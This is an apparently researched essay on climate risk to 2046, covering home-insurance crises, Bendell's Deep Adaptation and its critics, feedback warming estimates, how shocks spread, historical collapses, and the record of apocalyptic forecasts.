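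Several Florida insurers failed after 2020 and others stopped selling policies. Homeowners turned to Citizens, a state-backed insurer of last resort, which had about 1.4 million policies at its peak in 2023. If Citizens runs out of money after a hurricane, it can put a surcharge on most property and car insurance in the state, so people far from the coast share the risk.

Lawsuits were also part of the problem. Florida had less than a tenth of the country's home insurance claims but more than three quarters of the lawsuits over them. In 2022 the legislature ended a rule that made insurers pay the legal fees of customers who won in court. New companies then entered the market, and Citizens had fewer than 800,000 policies by late 2025, even though two major hurricanes hit the state in 2024.

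California had a different problem. A law that voters passed in 1988 requires the state to approve rates, and for decades officials made insurers base them on past losses rather than on models of future fires. State Farm, the largest home insurer, stopped accepting new customers in 2023 and said in 2024 that it would drop 72,000 policies. The FAIR Plan, which insurers must jointly fund to cover people who can't get insurance elsewhere, grew from about 200,000 policies in 2020 to more than 600,000 in 2025.

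Then the Los Angeles fires caused $53 billion of damage, according to EM-DAT, and the FAIR Plan had to collect $1 billion from its member companies, which could pass part of the bill to their customers. World Weather Attribution estimated that warming had made the fire weather about 35 percent more likely. The state now lets insurers use forward-looking models if they agree to cover more homes in risky areas, which should bring some insurers back at higher prices.

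In Australia the main difficulty is cost. The country's Actuaries Institute estimated that 15 percent of households needed more than four weeks' income to pay for home insurance in 2024, up from 12 percent a year earlier. Since 2022 a public pool with a A$10 billion government guarantee has taken over insurers' cyclone risk, mainly to lower premiums in the north. It does not cover floods unrelated to cyclones, such as those that wrecked Lismore in 2022. The government has been buying houses there so that people can leave the flood plain.

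Climate change explains only part of the rise in premiums. The economists Benjamin Keys and Philip Mulder found that the average American home premium rose by 33 percent between 2020 and 2023, or 13 percent after inflation. They attribute about a third of the growth in recent years to higher building costs and about a fifth to a rapid repricing of disaster risk. Only part of that fifth reflects climate change, because reinsurers, which insure insurers, were also correcting prices that had been too low and paying more for capital. More people have also moved to risky coasts and forests.

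Cheap public insurance can add to the danger by encouraging people to build there. If the state charges the full price instead, poorer owners may go without cover. About one American homeowner in 13 already has none. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told the US Senate in February 2025 that in 10 or 15 years there would be parts of the country where "you can't get a mortgage" because insurers had left. We can check his forecast between 2035 and 2040.

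### North America and Australia to 2046

Smoke will probably kill more North Americans than flames, floods or storm surges over these two decades. A 2025 study led by Minghao Qiu estimated that wildfire smoke contributed to about 41,000 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2020. It projected about 71,000 a year by 2050 if warming is high, which would be a little over 2 percent of American deaths. Filters and clean-air shelters could reduce the number, but smoke from Canada's record fires of 2023 reached cities that had never prepared for it.

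Water will be a growing problem in the American Southwest. The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people, and since 2000 it has carried roughly a fifth less water than in the twentieth century, partly because of warming. Farms use most of the river's water, so cities can maintain their supply by paying farmers to plant less. Rural towns that depend on irrigation will suffer much of the harm.

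Australia will have more fire weather in the south and heavier downpours in many places. The fires of 2019–20 killed 33 people directly and about 400 more through smoke, and destroyed around 3,000 homes. Another fire season that severe is likely before 2046. Some towns will shrink or move, as parts of Lismore already have, but most Australians live in large cities that have the money to repair roads, power lines and hospitals.

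This comes close to the loose reading for people in the riskiest places, who will face repeated evacuations, higher bills and houses they can't sell. But the United States, Canada and Australia together have only about 5 percent of the world's population, and all three have strong states. The greatest financial danger is a major hurricane that hits Miami or Tampa directly, which could bankrupt private insurers, exhaust Citizens' funds and leave Florida asking Washington for a bailout within weeks.

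## Deep Adaptation and the step from disaster to collapse

Anyone who forecasts societal collapse has to explain how disasters would do lasting damage to institutions over a large area. Florida, for example, would still have courts, police and full supermarkets even if its insurers failed. Bendell's *Deep Adaptation* is probably the most widely read recent forecast of collapse, but it is mostly about the disasters themselves.

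### Bendell's argument

Bendell studied climate change as a student in the early 1990s and then worked on sustainable business. Before writing the paper in 2018, he spent a couple of months reading recent climate research, which alarmed him. He wrote that temperatures and sea levels were rising faster than older models had projected. He thought the data since 2014 often showed "non-linear" change, meaning change that was speeding up and no longer followed the rate of human emissions, and he called this runaway climate change.

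He thought feedbacks were driving it, including the loss of Arctic ice and the release of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from thawing ground and warming seabeds. He expected grain harvests in the northern hemisphere to suffer and rice production in the tropics to fail sometimes. He predicted that this would lead to "starvation, destruction, migration, disease and war", including in rich countries. He told his readers that they would lose power and water, depend on neighbours for food, and "fear being violently killed before starving to death".

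Bendell's dates were vaguer. He expected massive harm to farming within twenty years, or by 2038. MinnPost's *New outlook on global warming* (2018) reported that by "near-term" he meant collapse in less than ten years, or by 2028. In the 2020 edition, he expected disruptions to societies' "basic functioning", also in less than ten years. None of these deadlines has passed. He also described people who wrongly expected harvests to fail and civilisation to collapse within twelve months, but he did not endorse their date.

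### How "inevitable" changed

Bendell submitted the paper to a journal, which rejected it. The reviewers wanted him to build on existing research about collapse and not to dishearten readers by calling it inevitable. He replied that management studies had no research on global collapse. Two years later, he acknowledged that other fields had studied collapse extensively and that he had not known about their work.

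He also changed several key phrases in the 2020 edition:

| 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|
| "an inevitable near-term social collapse" | "what I believe to be an inevitable near-term societal collapse" |
| "social collapse is now inevitable" | "societal collapse is now likely, inevitable or already unfolding" |
| "uncontrollable levels of climate change" | "probably uncontrollable levels of climate change" |
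| Carbon dioxide already in the air may bring more than 5°C of warming | Claim removed |

In *A Year of Deep Adaptation*, Bendell explains that his discussion groups ask members to accept that collapse is likely, inevitable or already unfolding, so that they can talk on that basis. That is a sensible rule for a support group, but the movement's shared belief is hard to test because these are three different claims.

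In the 2020 edition, Bendell still called collapse inevitable, but conceded that proving this would require more discussion of society, economics and politics. He based his conclusion on an overview of those subjects that he had "not yet published", so the paper lacked the most important step in its argument. He tries to supply that step in his 2023 book, *Breaking Together*, with chapters on money, energy and food.

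### Critics from the climate movement

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt, who were members of Extinction Rebellion and other climate groups, criticised the Deep Adaptation paper in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (2020). They agreed that some form of collapse was plausible if governments did too little, but argued that neither climate science nor social science showed it to be inevitable.

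Nicholas and colleagues thought Bendell's case depended on two feedbacks, Arctic ice and methane. He had repeated Wadhams's claim that an ice-free Arctic would add half as much warming as humanity's carbon dioxide had caused, or about 0.4°C. They cited research that put the effect of ice-free summers at about 0.15°C. To add 0.4°C, the Arctic would have to lose its ice all year round. For methane, Bendell had used data from Arctic News, a blog that once extended a curve to predict 20°C of global warming by 2040.

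Bendell's supporters also pointed to "tipping cascades", in which one tipping point triggers the next. His critics answered that the scientists who proposed the idea expected a cascade to begin at 2°C of warming or more and to take centuries or millennia. The temperature threshold is less reassuring now that long-term warming could reach 2°C in the 2040s, but the timescale still holds and matters more for a claim about 2046.

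Bendell (2020), in *The worst argument to try to win*, had already complained that climate scientists' comments in Vice about his paper were too vague to assess. He invited them to comment on the text itself, and two did. He answered Nicholas and his colleagues line by line. He cited published studies of the IPCC's excessive caution, and he resented the comparison with climate deniers because he had campaigned for emissions cuts for decades. He had a point about the IPCC, since the world is on course to pass 1.5°C earlier than the panel once projected, but that doesn't show that societies will collapse.

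His second edition, published less than two weeks after the critique, was more careful about the ice. It said the extra warming would come only after the Arctic had lost its ice for a whole year, and that some scientists expected less.

### The claims eight years later

Bendell (2026), in *The Alarmists Were Right and That Matters Now More Than Ever*, argues that the Deep Adaptation paper has since been "reviewed by reality". He lists a dozen claims about climate change that he says experts disputed in 2018 and now largely accept. The first two are that sea-level rise is accelerating and that climate change as a whole probably is too.

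He was right about both. The first was less controversial than he suggests, because a team led by the scientist Steve Nerem had reported the acceleration in a leading journal five months before "Deep Adaptation" appeared. He deserves more credit for the second, since many prominent climate scientists were still denying several years later that warming had sped up.

But warming can accelerate without running away. Part of the recent acceleration comes from cleaner air, which Bendell himself warned about at the UN climate summit in 2022. That is a human cause, not a feedback. The paper's other claims have done less well, especially those about people:

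| Claim in *Deep Adaptation* | Type | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise is accelerating | Physical | Correct |
| Sea-level rise may soon become exponential | Physical | No sign of it |
| Climate change is speeding up | Physical | Correct |
| Change no longer follows human emissions | Physical | Not supported |
| More than two thirds of the Arctic's September ice has gone | Physical | Wrong, the loss is about a third |
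| The Arctic will have an ice-free summer within a few years | Physical | Wrong |
| Farming will suffer massively by 2038 | Social | Not so far, with world cereal harvests near their record |
| Hunger, disease and war will disrupt societies by 2028 or 2030 | Social | More war and acute hunger, but mostly not because of the climate |
| Power, water and food supplies will fail in rich countries | Social | Only local and temporary failures |

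The error about Arctic ice was avoidable because Bendell also gave the rate of loss. At 13.2 percent a decade since 1980, the ice would have shrunk by about half by 2018, not two thirds.

His description of collapse has also become milder. Bendell (2026), in *The Deep Adaptation Framework*, says that most people will experience a "creeping collapse" as a rising cost of living. He blames monopolies, monetary policy and wars as well as damage to the climate and nature. Millions of people are struggling with higher prices, but by that standard the high inflation of the 1970s might also count as a collapse. A rising cost of living is far less severe than taps running dry and neighbours turning murderous, and it fits the loose reading of "dystopian" much better than the strict one.

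### How much warming feedbacks could add by 2046

Feedbacks from permafrost, the seabed and the Amazon are real, so what matters is how large they could be in twenty years. For carbon dioxide, the IPCC's best estimate gives a simple rule:

added warming ≈ 1.65°C × trillions of tonnes of carbon released

Methane breaks down in about a decade, so its effect depends mostly on how much enters the air each year. Human activities emit roughly 360 million tonnes a year, and the IPCC estimates that human methane emissions have caused about 0.5°C of warming. A lasting increase in emissions should therefore add roughly:

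added warming ≈ 0.5°C × extra tonnes a year ÷ 360 million

These rules allow a rough calculation with deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

| Feedback | Assumption for 2026–2046 | Added warming by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from permafrost | 1 billion tonnes of carbon a year | 0.03°C |
| Methane from thawing land | 20 million extra tonnes a year | 0.03°C |
| Methane from the Arctic seabed | 17 million extra tonnes a year | 0.02°C |
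| Amazon dieback | 30 billion tonnes of carbon in total | 0.05°C |
| Arctic sea ice | No ice in late summer, every year | About 0.1°C |

Permafrost is frozen ground that contains about 1.5 trillion tonnes of carbon, nearly twice as much as the air. As it thaws, microbes break down old plant matter and release carbon dioxide, or methane where the soil is waterlogged. A release of a billion tonnes of carbon a year, near the top of the IPCC's range for a world about 2°C warmer, would be less than a tenth of what humanity emits. The release would continue for centuries, so its total effect could be much larger than these figures suggest.

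The seabed holds methane in hydrates, ice-like solids that are stable only under cold and pressure. In 2010 some scientists warned that warming could release 50 billion tonnes of this methane within a few years, about ten times the amount in the air today. But heat penetrates the sediment slowly, and microbes consume much of the gas before it reaches the surface. The 17 million tonnes in the table would double the highest published estimate for the shallow seas off eastern Siberia, where other researchers have measured only about 3 million.

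Atmospheric methane rose at a record rate between 2020 and 2022. Researchers attribute this mainly to emissions from tropical wetlands and farming, and to a temporary slowdown in the chemical reactions that remove methane from the air. Tropical wetlands emit more methane as they get warmer and wetter, but this feedback could plausibly add only hundredths of a degree of warming by 2046.

The Amazon makes some of its own rain, because its trees return water to the air. Enough warming and deforestation could dry out parts of the forest and turn them into scrub or open woodland. In 2022 a team led by David Armstrong McKay estimated that this could begin at about 3.5°C of warming, or as low as 2°C, and would typically take a century. They estimated that a partial dieback would release 30 billion tonnes of carbon. The table assumes all of this happens in 20 years, about five times faster. The loss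 of rain would probably hurt people sooner than the carbon would, since farms and hydroelectric dams in southern Brazil depend on moisture from the forest.

Together these feedbacks would add a little over 0.2°C, less than half of the 0.6°C that Spratt and Dunlop added in their 2050 scenario. Some of this warming, particularly the effect of the ice, is already in the recent trend. If all of it were additional to that trend, the world would reach the temperature projected for 2046 about seven years early. It would be worse if forests and soils elsewhere stopped absorbing the roughly 3 billion tonnes of carbon they now take up each year, which could add another 0.1°C or more by 2046. The total would be serious, but most of the warming would still come from human emissions.

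### Three kinds of collapse

If the feedbacks cannot cause a collapse by 2046 through temperature alone, the case that one will happen depends on how societies respond. In 2022 the philosophers Daniel Steel, Tyler DesRoches and Kian Mintz-Woo complained that climate scientists had said little about how collapse might happen. They defined collapse as the loss of a society's ability to keep order and provide necessities such as food and water, and described three versions.

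In a local collapse, vulnerable places lose that ability while most of the world adapts. In a "broken world", many cities and some national governments fail, and the survivors face persistent shortages of food and water. In a global collapse, people abandon nearly all large cities, no working states remain and the population falls sharply. The strict reading of "dystopian" requires at least something like the broken world, but evidence of local collapse is much easier to find. For example, Haiti's government has lost most of its capital to gangs, while the Dominican Republic next door has not collapsed.

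Steel and his colleagues also distinguished three routes to collapse. Climate damage can destroy a society directly. It can also start a harmful loop, in which food shortages lead to fighting and the fighting prevents people from adapting. Or it can leave a society too weak to survive an unrelated shock, such as a pandemic. They did not estimate the probability of each, and wanted researchers to study them.

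### What makes shocks spread

A local disaster becomes a wider one when one failure causes others. In the simplest model, each failure causes an average of R more, and each of those does the same. If R is below 1, the expected total is:

failures = 1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives two failures in total, and an R of 0.9 gives ten. At 1 or above, failures can keep spreading until nothing is left to fail. A modest increase in R therefore makes a large difference when a system is already fragile, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from past disasters in a straight line. But nobody can measure R for the whole world, and it changes as people respond.

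In Texas in February 2021, failures in the gas and electricity systems made each other worse. Extreme cold froze gas wells and power stations, and the grid operator had to cut off customers. Some of the cuts shut down equipment that supplied gas to power stations, leaving the stations with even less fuel. More than 4.5 million homes lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. The operator later said that the grid had been within minutes of a complete failure that could have lasted weeks. The same could happen during a heatwave, when power stations and air conditioners both work less well.

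Debt can spread a shock through a whole economy. Sri Lanka ran out of foreign currency in 2022 after the pandemic stopped tourism, the government cut taxes and banned chemical fertiliser, and oil prices rose. The country could not buy enough fuel, so buses stopped, power failed for hours a day and food prices nearly doubled. Protesters occupied the president's residence and he fled. But parliament chose a successor, the International Monetary Fund lent about $3 billion, and Sri Lankans voted in a new president in 2024. The state survived, although many families are still poorer than before the crisis.

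Several shocks at once are harder to handle than one, and shocks that share a cause are more likely to coincide. If three independent disasters each have a 10 percent chance of happening in a given year, all three will coincide about once in a thousand years. A strong El Niño can make such coincidences far more common by bringing drought to several farming regions in the same year. Reserves that would cover any one of these losses may then run out.

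### What absorbs them

Three consecutive harvests a tenth below demand would empty the world's cereal reserves. Governments would start hoarding long before the reserves ran out, and people who could not afford the remaining grain would go hungry first.

Trade both spreads shocks and absorbs them. A country that imports wheat suffers when a distant exporter has a drought, but it can also survive the loss of its own crop. Linked power grids also do both. On 28 April 2025, a failure on the Spanish grid cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million people. Connections to France and Morocco helped engineers restart the Spanish system, and most homes had electricity by the next morning.

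The speed of rebuilding matters as much as the size of the first loss. If a storm destroys a fifth of a town's homes and the town can replace 3 percent of its original homes each year, recovery will take nearly seven years. The town will recover fully between storms that come every ten years, but it will shrink if they come every five. More frequent disasters can therefore cause a place to decline even if they are no more severe.

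The Caribbean island of Dominica came close to this trap. In 2015 a tropical storm cost it about 90 percent of a year's output, and in 2017 Hurricane Maria cost it more than twice a year's output. Foreign aid and the sale of passports to wealthy foreigners paid for much of the rebuilding, and the country held an election in 2019. Donors can afford aid on that scale for an island of about 70,000 people, but not for a dozen large countries at once.

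The COVID-19 pandemic tested what happens when nearly every country is in crisis at once. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. World output fell by roughly 3 percent in 2020. The UN estimates that global life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, then rose to 73.3 by 2024. Food kept moving and hardly any states broke down. That is encouraging, but the virus left farms, ports and power lines intact and mostly killed people past working age. Rich countries also borrowed trillions, which would be harder to do again now that their debts are larger.

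### How past societies met climate shocks

Historians can compare societies that had similar weather but different outcomes. In the early 1640s, cold and drought ruined harvests across East Asia. In China, the Ming dynasty was already short of money and fighting on two fronts, and rebels took Beijing in 1644. Japan had a severe famine in the same years, but it was at peace, and the shogunate released grain and limited sake brewing. The shogunate stayed in power until 1868.

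In 2021 Dagomar Degroot and his colleagues criticised historians and scientists for looking mainly for climate disasters. They collected cases from the past 2,000 years in which people had coped with changes in climate by trading, moving, changing their crops or reforming their institutions. Seventeenth-century Dutch merchants, for example, profited from selling stored grain when harvests failed elsewhere. Their research corrects a real bias, but it can't show how often societies coped, because they too chose which cases to study. One group's success could come at another's expense.

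Even famous collapses were usually slow. Lake sediments suggest that the droughts that helped end the Classic Maya cities of Central America reduced rainfall by about half. People left the southern cities over more than a century, while Chichén Itzá and others in the north grew. At that pace, a collapse that began in 2026 would still be in its early stages in 2046.

The most worrying precedent is the end of the Late Bronze Age, around 1200 BC. Over about 50 years, the palaces of Greece, the Hittite empire and several trading cities on the Syrian coast fell amid drought, war and earthquakes. The archaeologist Eric Cline thinks these societies' dependence on trade with each other helped the damage spread. But Egypt survived, though weakened, and the Phoenician cities later prospered. Nobody knows how much each cause contributed.

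In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, lead author of *Climate Endgame*, examines more than 400 societies over five thousand years. He argues that states built on domination become fragile as a small elite takes more of the wealth, until a drought, invasion or disease makes them collapse. Collapse was often good for ordinary people who survived it, because they escaped taxes and forced labour. Skeletons suggest that people in western Europe grew taller after the fall of Rome. This may be partly because deaths had reduced the population, leaving more land per person.

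Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be much worse than earlier ones. Most people today can't grow their own food, almost every country belongs to one connected economy, and nine states have nuclear weapons. These are strong reasons to fear the consequences of a collapse but weaker evidence that one is near, because the economy people depend on also lets them ship grain across an ocean in a few weeks, which Maya farmers couldn't do in a drought.

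### The case for worry

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and his colleagues gave four reasons to study the worst outcomes. Climate change has contributed to collapses and mass extinctions before. It could set off other disasters, such as war or epidemics, and make societies more vulnerable to several failures at once. It could also leave survivors less able to recover, for example after a nuclear war. A fragile world could suffer a catastrophe at 2°C, so their argument doesn't require extreme warming.

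Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers had, if anything, studied extreme scenarios too much, because thousands of papers rely on an implausibly high emissions path. Kemp's team answered that catastrophic risks remained neglected and were both plausible and safe to study. The two sides are describing different subjects. Climate modellers have published many studies of very high emissions, but few people have studied how a food shock, a debt crisis and a war might combine at moderate warming. The second subject is more relevant to 2046, and with so little research on it, neither confident reassurance nor a confident forecast of collapse has much support.

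Derailment risk is one way things could get steadily worse. Laurie Laybourn, Joseph Evans and James Dyke, who developed the idea in a 2023 paper, warned that the effects of climate change could distract governments from dealing with its causes. Floods and food prices would take up money and attention, governments would focus on domestic problems, and countries would cut emissions more slowly, leading to more warming and more crises.

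Shocks can also lead countries to cut emissions faster. When Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, several governments reopened or kept coal plants, as the theory would predict. But they also sped up wind and solar construction, and emissions from the EU's power sector fell by a record 19 percent in 2023. Even where shocks derail efforts to cut emissions, most of the extra warming would come after 2046.

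Derailment could hurt people much sooner by using up the money for protection. Hurricane Melissa did about $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica in October 2025, or 41 percent of the country's annual output. A catastrophe bond paid out $150 million, less than 2 percent of the damage. Jamaica could still borrow because it had cut its public debt by more than half, relative to the size of its economy, over the previous decade. Many countries are in a worse position. The UN's trade and development agency calculated in 2025 that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on health or education. After a disaster, their governments may have to choose between repairing the old power lines and building flood defences against the next storm.

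## How to judge a forecast of catastrophe within two decades

Nobody has measured how likely climate shocks are to combine to cause a collapse, so readers have to judge a forecast of collapse by the 2040s on its reasoning and on how similar forecasts turned out.

| Forecast | Original type | Deadline | Result so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world warms by 3°C | Scenario | 2050 | Very unlikely on present trends | Extra feedbacks without a calculation |
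| Siberian cold and wars in Europe | Scenario | 2010–2025 | Did not happen | Ocean currents collapse far too quickly |
| The Arctic loses its summer ice | Forecast | 2013–2016 | Did not happen | A short trend extended to zero |
| Severe coral bleaching becomes common | Forecast | About 2020 | Happened | A vague threshold |
| The worst days in Gulf cities pass the survival limit | Projection | 2071–2100 | Open | Headlines turned a few days into a permanent condition |
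| Hundreds of millions starve | Forecast | 1970s | Did not happen | No allowance for rising yields |
| 50 million environmental refugees | Forecast | 2010 | No sign of it, but nobody counted | Exposure mistaken for migration |
| Billions of deaths | Severity category | 2050 | No sign of it | No estimate behind the number |
| Societies collapse in most of the world | Forecast | 2028–2038 | Open | No argument for the step from damage to collapse |

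Each of these forecasts started from a real problem, such as thinning ice or hunger in India. In five of the nine, journalists, officials or campaigners then made the original statement sound more certain than it was.

Physical forecasts did well when they relied on a measured limit, as with corals, and badly when they extended a short trend, as with Arctic ice. Forecasts about people mostly went wrong because forecasters assumed that people would not adapt. Ehrlich did not expect Indian farmers to nearly double their wheat harvest, and Myers seems to have assumed that people on threatened land would leave it. The claim about Syria's war concerned the past, but its weakest link also involved human behavior, in the connection between displaced farmers and an uprising.

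### Six questions to ask

A 2024 forecast by Gretta Pecl, a marine ecologist at the University of Tasmania, shows how to use these lessons. She expected "major societal disruption within the next five years", with authorities overwhelmed by extreme events and food production disrupted. The Irish Times published her comment in *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024), a reprint of a Guardian report.

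1. What kind of statement is it? Pecl said what she thought would happen and by when, so it is a forecast. If she had described a scenario, its failure to happen would not count against her.

2. What exactly would happen, where and by when? Her deadline is May 2029, but she named no place and did not define "major". Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that has studied old long-range forecasts, warns that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge. It also cites a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. That one is easy to check, and it was about 3 percent too high. A checkable version of Pecl's forecast might be that more than 10 percent of humanity will be undernourished in 2028.

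3. How fast would things have to change? The answer is (threshold − present level) ÷ years. The undernourished share was 7.8 percent in 2025, so it would have to rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year to reach 10 percent in 2028. It has recently been falling by about 0.3 points a year.

4. How have similar forecasts done? The comparison should involve the same mechanism and a similar time span. Climate models have projected average warming well, but that is little evidence for a forecast of social breakdown.

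5. What has to happen in between? Extreme events would have to become more frequent, overwhelm governments, cut food production and disrupt societies far from the damage. In Pakistan in 2022 the disaster was enormous, but the government kept functioning.

6. What would count against it? Good harvests and no increase in state breakdown by May 2029 should count against Pecl's forecast. If a forecaster would treat every possible outcome as confirmation, the forecast can't be tested.

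### A record of expired apocalypses

Rode and Fischbeck (2019), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to compile the record of such forecasts. In *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*, they gathered 79 predictions by public figures from online sources, then looked up each speaker's background.

Of 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, 48 had expired by the end of 2020 and all 48 were wrong, according to a 2021 university announcement. Predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe an average of 22 years away, and later ones put it an average of 21 years away. For half a century, therefore, public figures have been placing the catastrophe about two decades away.

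Rode and Fischbeck (2021) also found in *Apocalypse now?* that predictions that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people, so the media may prefer confident predictions without being hostile to science. Rode and Fischbeck argue that scientists who try to appear unanimous can make the danger seem more serious but damage their own credibility. This is plausible, though online attention to a prediction does not show how many people believe it.

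No successes in 48 attempts looks damning, but the record can't rule out a small risk. If each prediction had a 6 percent chance of coming true, all 48 would still fail about one time in 20:

0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05

That calculation assumes the predictions were independent. In fact some people made several, so the 48 failures amount to fewer separate tests.

Some of the expired predictions were also about when it would be too late to act. In July 2009 the future King Charles said the world had 96 months to avert "irretrievable" collapse. July 2017 passed without a collapse, but his claim was that collapse would be unavoidable by then, which is much harder to check.

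Critics who collect failed forecasts also tend to miss the successful ones. The website Fabius Maximus (2018) published a history of left-wing "alarmists" and asked readers to post dated forecasts they had found. It left out projections based on the IPCC's emissions scenarios. Readers who answer such a request are more likely to remember a celebrity's doomsday date than Hoegh-Guldberg's paper on corals.

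The most extreme forecasts are harder to test against the record. Rode and Fischbeck note that people observe apocalyptic forecasts "only in their failure". If civilisation had collapsed in 1995, nobody would have compiled the list in 2019. Survivors will always find a past without a global collapse, whether the danger was tiny or they were lucky.

This matters less for smaller catastrophes. If hundreds of millions of people had died of famine in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, historians could certainly have counted the deaths, so his failed forecast is real evidence. Many people would also survive in a world that was "dystopian" in the strict sense, and some could record it.

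### When scientists expected too little

A list of exaggerated warnings also leaves out the times when scientists underestimated a danger. In the early 1980s, most models projected that industrial gases would slowly destroy a few percent of the ozone layer. In 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent in a decade. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

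Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the gases that deplete the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover. Warnings of its destruction helped to prevent the damage, so they might now look like failed forecasts.

In 2001 the IPCC thought large, abrupt climate changes were likely only if the world warmed by about 5°C. Many researchers now put some tipping points between 1°C and 2°C of warming. In June 2021 the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6°C, breaking the country's previous record by 4.6°C, which astonished many climate scientists. Earlier models also underestimated how fast the Arctic's summer ice would disappear, and the IPCC's 1996 projections underestimated how much ice sheets would melt.

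These were mostly errors about nature, whereas the worst exaggerations in the nine cases were about people. So few examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a forecaster should allow for physical change to be faster than models project, and should not assume that societies will fail to respond.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities suggest. For example, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance should happen. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone who forecasts the average chance of rain every day can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

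The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose four people each assess ten warnings of disaster, only one of which comes true:

| Forecaster | Probability given to every warning | Brier score |
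|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 90% | 0.73 |
| Undecided | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 10% | 0.09 |
| Dismissive | 0% | 0.10 |

The calibrated forecaster scores (0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.09. The alarmed forecaster scores very badly, but the dismissive one scores almost as well as the calibrated one, despite ruling out a disaster that happened. The gap between those two would be smaller if disasters were rarer.

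The score also gives every event equal weight. A city that prepared for all ten warnings might waste money nine times and save thousands of lives the tenth. A low probability is therefore a poor reason to ignore a possible catastrophe.

### What forecasters expect by 2050

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts of political and economic events have been unusually accurate. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022) collected 1,377 forecasts from 51 of them. They mostly expected gradual damage by mid-century:

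| Outcome | Recent level | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heat deaths around 2050 | About 308,000 in 2019 | 33% for 400,000 to 500,000 a year, 17% for over 600,000 |
| Storm deaths, average for 2041–2050 | 1,723 in 2020 | 57% for 5,000 to 20,000 a year, 3% for 80,000 or more |
| FAO's real food price index in 2050 | 125 in 2021 | 22% for 150 or more |

The heat figures come from a different database than the Lancet Countdown's 546,000 a year, so only the change in them is informative. The storm death counts exclude people who die later from hunger or disease. The group gave a 1 percent chance that climate change would be a necessary cause of human extinction by 2100, and most individual answers were far lower. Good Judgment calls societal collapse "another matter" but reports no probability for it.

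In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of wider catastrophes, defined as events that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In a post written with the organisers, Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 0.85 percent by 2030, 3.85 percent by 2050 and 9.05 percent by 2100. A straight line between the first two figures gives a little over 3 percent by 2046.

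The published results do not include a separate figure for climate change. For 2050 they give 1.83 percent for nuclear war, 0.73 percent for artificial intelligence and 0.015 percent for natural events such as asteroids. Subtracting these from the total leaves about 1.3 percent for everything else, including pandemics and climate change. This is only a rough estimate, because medians don't add up exactly and climate change could help cause a nuclear war. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that specialists put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while superforecasters put it at 9 percent.

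The organisers could not wait until 2050 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they rewarded participants who correctly predicted one another's answers. This gave people a reason to think carefully, but it could also favour whatever view was already common.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored short-term forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Individual superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, but neither group did better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Combining many people's forecasts worked better. Participants expected too much progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and too little in artificial intelligence. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried participants were about 2100, so a good short-term record doesn't show whose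 long-term forecast to trust.

Forecasts are rarely tested over two decades. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined judgments from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Expertise can therefore help with forecasts this long, but only on some subjects.

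In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asked users of the public forecasting website Metaculus about a fall of that size within any five years. By August 2025 the 398 participants put the chance at 35 percent, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* gives a 9 percent chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would be caused by climate change or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Multiplying the two gives about a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe from either cause by 2100. But few participants will be alive to see their forecasts scored, so they have little reason to be careful.

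### What climate scientists told The Guardian

In January 2024 The Guardian contacted 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports published since 2018. Its article *‘Hopeless and broken’* reports that 380 replied, from 35 countries. Of the respondents, 77 percent expected at least 2.5°C of warming this century, 42 percent expected more than 3°C, and 6 percent thought the world would stay within 1.5°C.

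The newspaper's other report said many of the scientists envisaged a "semi-dystopian" future of famines, conflicts and mass migration. The phrase comes from an unnamed South African scientist, who was writing about the global south. The Guardian gave percentages for temperature and the obstacles to climate action, but not for famine, war or collapse. It also gave no date for the semi-dystopian future, so its survey can't show how many IPCC authors expect most of the world to be dystopian by 2046.

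The comments also varied widely. James Renwick, a climate scientist in New Zealand, said that climate change had the potential to kill "millions, if not billions", which describes how bad it could be, not how likely those deaths are. Peter Cox of the University of Exeter thought that climate change was already dangerous but that passing 2°C would not be "game over".

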